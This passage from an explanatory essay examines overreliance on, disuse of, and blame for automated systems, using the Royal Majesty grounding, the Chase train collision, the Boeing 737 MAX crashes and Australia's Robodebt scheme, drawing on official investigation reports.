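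A second receiver, which used radio signals from land, could have exposed the error. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at five and six o'clock on the second afternoon and found them about a mile apart. By then they must have differed by more than ten miles. He may have sincerely remembered a check he never made, like the pilots who "remembered" cues that were not there. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the receivers.

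That evening the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy about 15 miles away. The second officer, who took over at eight, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. The second officer did nothing when lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. At 10.25 the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles off course. It had sailed on bad data for more than 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours Lee and See give. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

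The NTSB did not establish why the owner, Majesty Cruise Line, had bought this system, but it described an industry that hoped to save money by putting fewer people on the bridge. Some designs eliminated the lookout, but the *Royal Majesty* still had lookouts, who saw the evidence that the officer ignored.

It is clearer that the owner saved money on training. The autopilot's manufacturer sold classroom and simulator courses, but Majesty Cruise Line bought none, and no international rule required it to. The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks before the accident and had learned the system on the job in three weeks, along with his other duties. The manufacturer warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, the problem Bainbridge had described in 1983.

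The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on automation, the owner's failure to train them, faults in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. This division of responsibility is convincing because any of several changes could have prevented the grounding. The installer could have connected the GPS to a loud external alarm. The crew had left the depth alarm on its harbour setting of zero, and resetting it could have given them perhaps 40 minutes' warning.

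The officers' trust in the GPS was generally reasonable, since it had served the ship well for about three years. But their trust did not fall when the signal disappeared, so it lacked what Lee and See call temporal specificity.

### The muffled whistle at Chase

On 4 January 1987, three coupled locomotives belonging to the freight company Conrail ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, and onto the track of an Amtrak passenger train. The passenger train was travelling at 120 to 125 miles an hour when its driver braked, and it could not stop before hitting the locomotives from behind. The driver and 15 passengers died, and 174 other people were injured.

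The cab of each Conrail locomotive had lights that repeated the trackside signals. If a signal became more restrictive, a whistle sounded until the driver pressed and released a pedal. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988) reports that someone had wrapped the whistle in the leading cab tightly in duct tape. Nobody could hear it over the idling engine of a nearby locomotive. When investigators slit the tape, the whistle sounded at its normal 95 to 105 decibels.

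The investigators could not find out who had taped the whistle or when. The crew should have discovered the fault before they set off, but they did not test the warning system properly. The driver said he had heard a faint sound.

Other crews had silenced their whistles too. After the accident, federal inspectors reportedly found six to eight more taped whistles on Conrail locomotives, and a Conrail superintendent recalled six to ten cases in which someone had removed the whistle. One person may also silence an alarm that another later needs. In Wyoming in 1979, a brakeman on another railway had muted a whistle with a rag, and the crew that took over from him ran past a signal and hit another train. Two people died.

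The NTSB acknowledged that the whistle could be irritating. It was also probably redundant most of the time, since an attentive driver would already have seen the signal. Operators can tire of an alarm that is always accurate if it repeatedly alerts them to things they already know.

Until 1981, Conrail's electric freight locomotives on this line braked automatically if the driver did not obey a signal. Conrail then replaced them with diesels because it could use those anywhere on its network, which saved it a good deal of money. The diesels had the lights and the whistle but no automatic braking. When Amtrak, which owned the track, proposed to require automatic braking on every train, the other companies using the line objected to the cost. Conrail added that sudden braking could derail a freight train. Amtrak later dropped the requirement, although the NTSB had recommended it since 1978.

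Conrail kept the part of the system that warned the driver and gave up the part that could stop the train. A crew could reach the whistle by unsnapping six latches, and taping it took a few minutes.

The case is weaker evidence about disuse than the taped whistle makes it seem. The NTSB named two probable causes: marijuana had impaired the Conrail driver, and the regulator, Amtrak and Conrail had failed to ensure that every train had automatic braking. It listed the muffled whistle only as a contributing factor. A sober driver who watched the signals would have stopped without the whistle, and an impaired one might have pressed the pedal out of habit and carried on. Automatic brakes would have worked in either case. The regulator later ordered them for all trains on the line by January 1990.

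### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. These could make the aircraft unstable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

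Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. Congressional investigators quoted by AirInsight found that Boeing's December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX, required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made these pilots train in a simulator. CBS News reports that this could have cost Boeing up to $400 million. Boeing was also under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, the A320neo.

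Boeing tried not to describe MCAS as a new function, a description that might have led the FAA to examine it more closely and require the training. Hours after the FAA approved a redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the agency to remove all mention of it from the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed.

In 2016 a Boeing engineer who had watched a pilot struggle in a simulator asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, and another employee questioned the system's reliance on one sensor. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says that Boeing learned during development that pilots might be slow to diagnose a malfunction, but changed neither the design nor the training. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but in one simulator test a Boeing pilot took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic.

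Airline pilots could not match their trust in MCAS to its capabilities, because they did not know it existed. A claims handler who distrusts a fraud program can check its scores against the files and learn where it goes wrong, but a pilot who has never heard of MCAS cannot notice that it depends on one sensor, ask how often that sensor fails or practise switching the software off. If the nose drops unexpectedly, the pilot has to work out the cause from scratch. Good Morning America reports that the crews in both crashes were dealing with many other alarms at once.

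Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know what was moving the tail, because they already had a procedure for cutting power to the motor that tilts it. That procedure would have stopped MCAS too, but pilots had learned to recognise the fault it was meant for as a continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped and started. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, but the second still happened four months later. Pilots probably needed practice as well as information, and in January 2020 Boeing agreed to support simulator training.

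The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is less neutral than an NTSB investigation. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that the rules were at fault if a compliant model could crash twice in five months.

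### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began to automate its search for welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, was meant to save money. In its 2015–16 budget, the federal government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years through a package of welfare checks that included the scheme.

A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the department's data from the tax office often gave only a yearly total. The program divided the total evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two did not match, the person had to explain why, often by finding payslips several years old. If they could not, the department could raise a debt based on the average.

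Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly receives a benefit of A$500 in each of them. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The program averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit to A$50. It therefore calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

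Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people tend to claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn least, so averaging usually overstates what they earned while on benefits. It was least accurate for people with irregular work, who were among those most likely to need benefits.

Officials had warnings from the start. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that using averages in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the need for new legislation. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, wrote to the head of her department about the errors she was seeing. Several tribunal decisions also rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic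 injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department kept the scheme going until November 2019, when the government announced it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

The staff were in a different position from the pilots. Taylor understood how the system was going wrong and said so, but she had no power to stop it. An organisation that wants the savings from a system may treat an operator's well-founded distrust as resistance to change.

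A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, found in its July 2023 report that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It criticised how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was lawful. Mortgage Business quotes its remark about how far public servants would go to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* recounts the commission's particular criticism of two of those ministers. The commission rejected as untrue Scott Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging was an established practice, and found that Stuart Robert had publicly cited statistics he knew could not be right. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

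The scheme raised debts against more than 400,000 people, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The scheme did not produce the projected savings, which the commission described as unreal. The commission also counted the costs of running the scheme, trying to repair it and settling a class action. The government repaid or cancelled the unlawful debts and paid A$112 million in compensation under that settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

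### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations that built or bought it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

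In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that 737 MAX pilots had not completely followed the procedures in some cases. Boeing had designed the aircraft on the assumption that pilots would quickly correct a failure of MCAS, an automated flight-control system, but had not told them about the failure they were expected to correct.

The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* lost his job. He was not responsible for the choice of system, his inadequate training or the unconnected external alarm, although all of these mattered during his watch. But he could have increased the range of his radar or checked the other receiver, and he misled the master about the buoy. The NTSB was right to divide the blame between him, the owner and the designers.

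The Conrail driver went to prison for manslaughter. Elish's idea applies poorly to him, because he could see the signals and controlled the brakes. His obvious guilt still benefited the companies that had operated without automatic braking.

Robodebt passed the burden to people outside the organisation. A recipient who no longer had her payslips bore the consequences of a calculation she could neither see nor change. Elish's idea concerns operators, but in this case the person closest to the failure was the recipient who was billed.

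A reasonable test of blame is what the person could have known at the time and what they could have done about it. Operators who expect to be blamed regardless have the incentives described earlier to protect themselves, whether by following a system or overriding it.

### Successes without a report

Investigators study failures, so their reports cannot show how often a type of automation fails. Before the grounding, the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS had often lost its signal for a few minutes, which made the map on the display jump. The officers noticed each time and switched the autopilot to another mode. Those episodes appear in the NTSB's report only because the ship later ran aground. Similarly, without the Lion Air crash, few people would have heard that a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before and landed safely.

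The same problem affects statistics drawn from accidents. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine accidents in which poor knowledge of equipment contributed to 35. Such ignorance is probably dangerous, but if 35% of all crews knew their equipment poorly, they would appear in about 35% of accidents even if their ignorance made no difference. To measure the risk, researchers would also need to know how common poor knowledge was among crews that arrived safely.

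Official investigations also give a skewed picture of what goes wrong after adoption, because a ship running aground leads to an inquiry, but an office ignoring a program it paid for usually does not. Their reports therefore probably over-represent overreliance and abuse relative to the disuse and pretended use that waste money without hurting anyone.

Hindsight can make motives look clearer than they were. If the MAX had flown safely, Boeing's promise to Southwest would have looked like ordinary bargaining over price. The House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and read them knowing which system had failed. That knowledge makes a worried question about MCAS stand out, but the people who received it in 2016 were presumably also hearing about many problems that came to nothing. The contract proves that Boeing had an incentive to avoid simulator training, but not that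 each engineer or manager who played down MCAS was thinking of the money.

The Robodebt commission faced a similar difficulty. It said it lacked direct evidence of what had happened and had to piece events together from emails, briefs and other documents. The government that set up the inquiry may also have had a political interest in the result, because its opponents had run the scheme. The strongest evidence in such cases is what people wrote before anyone knew the outcome, such as the doubts lawyers raised about averaging in 2014.
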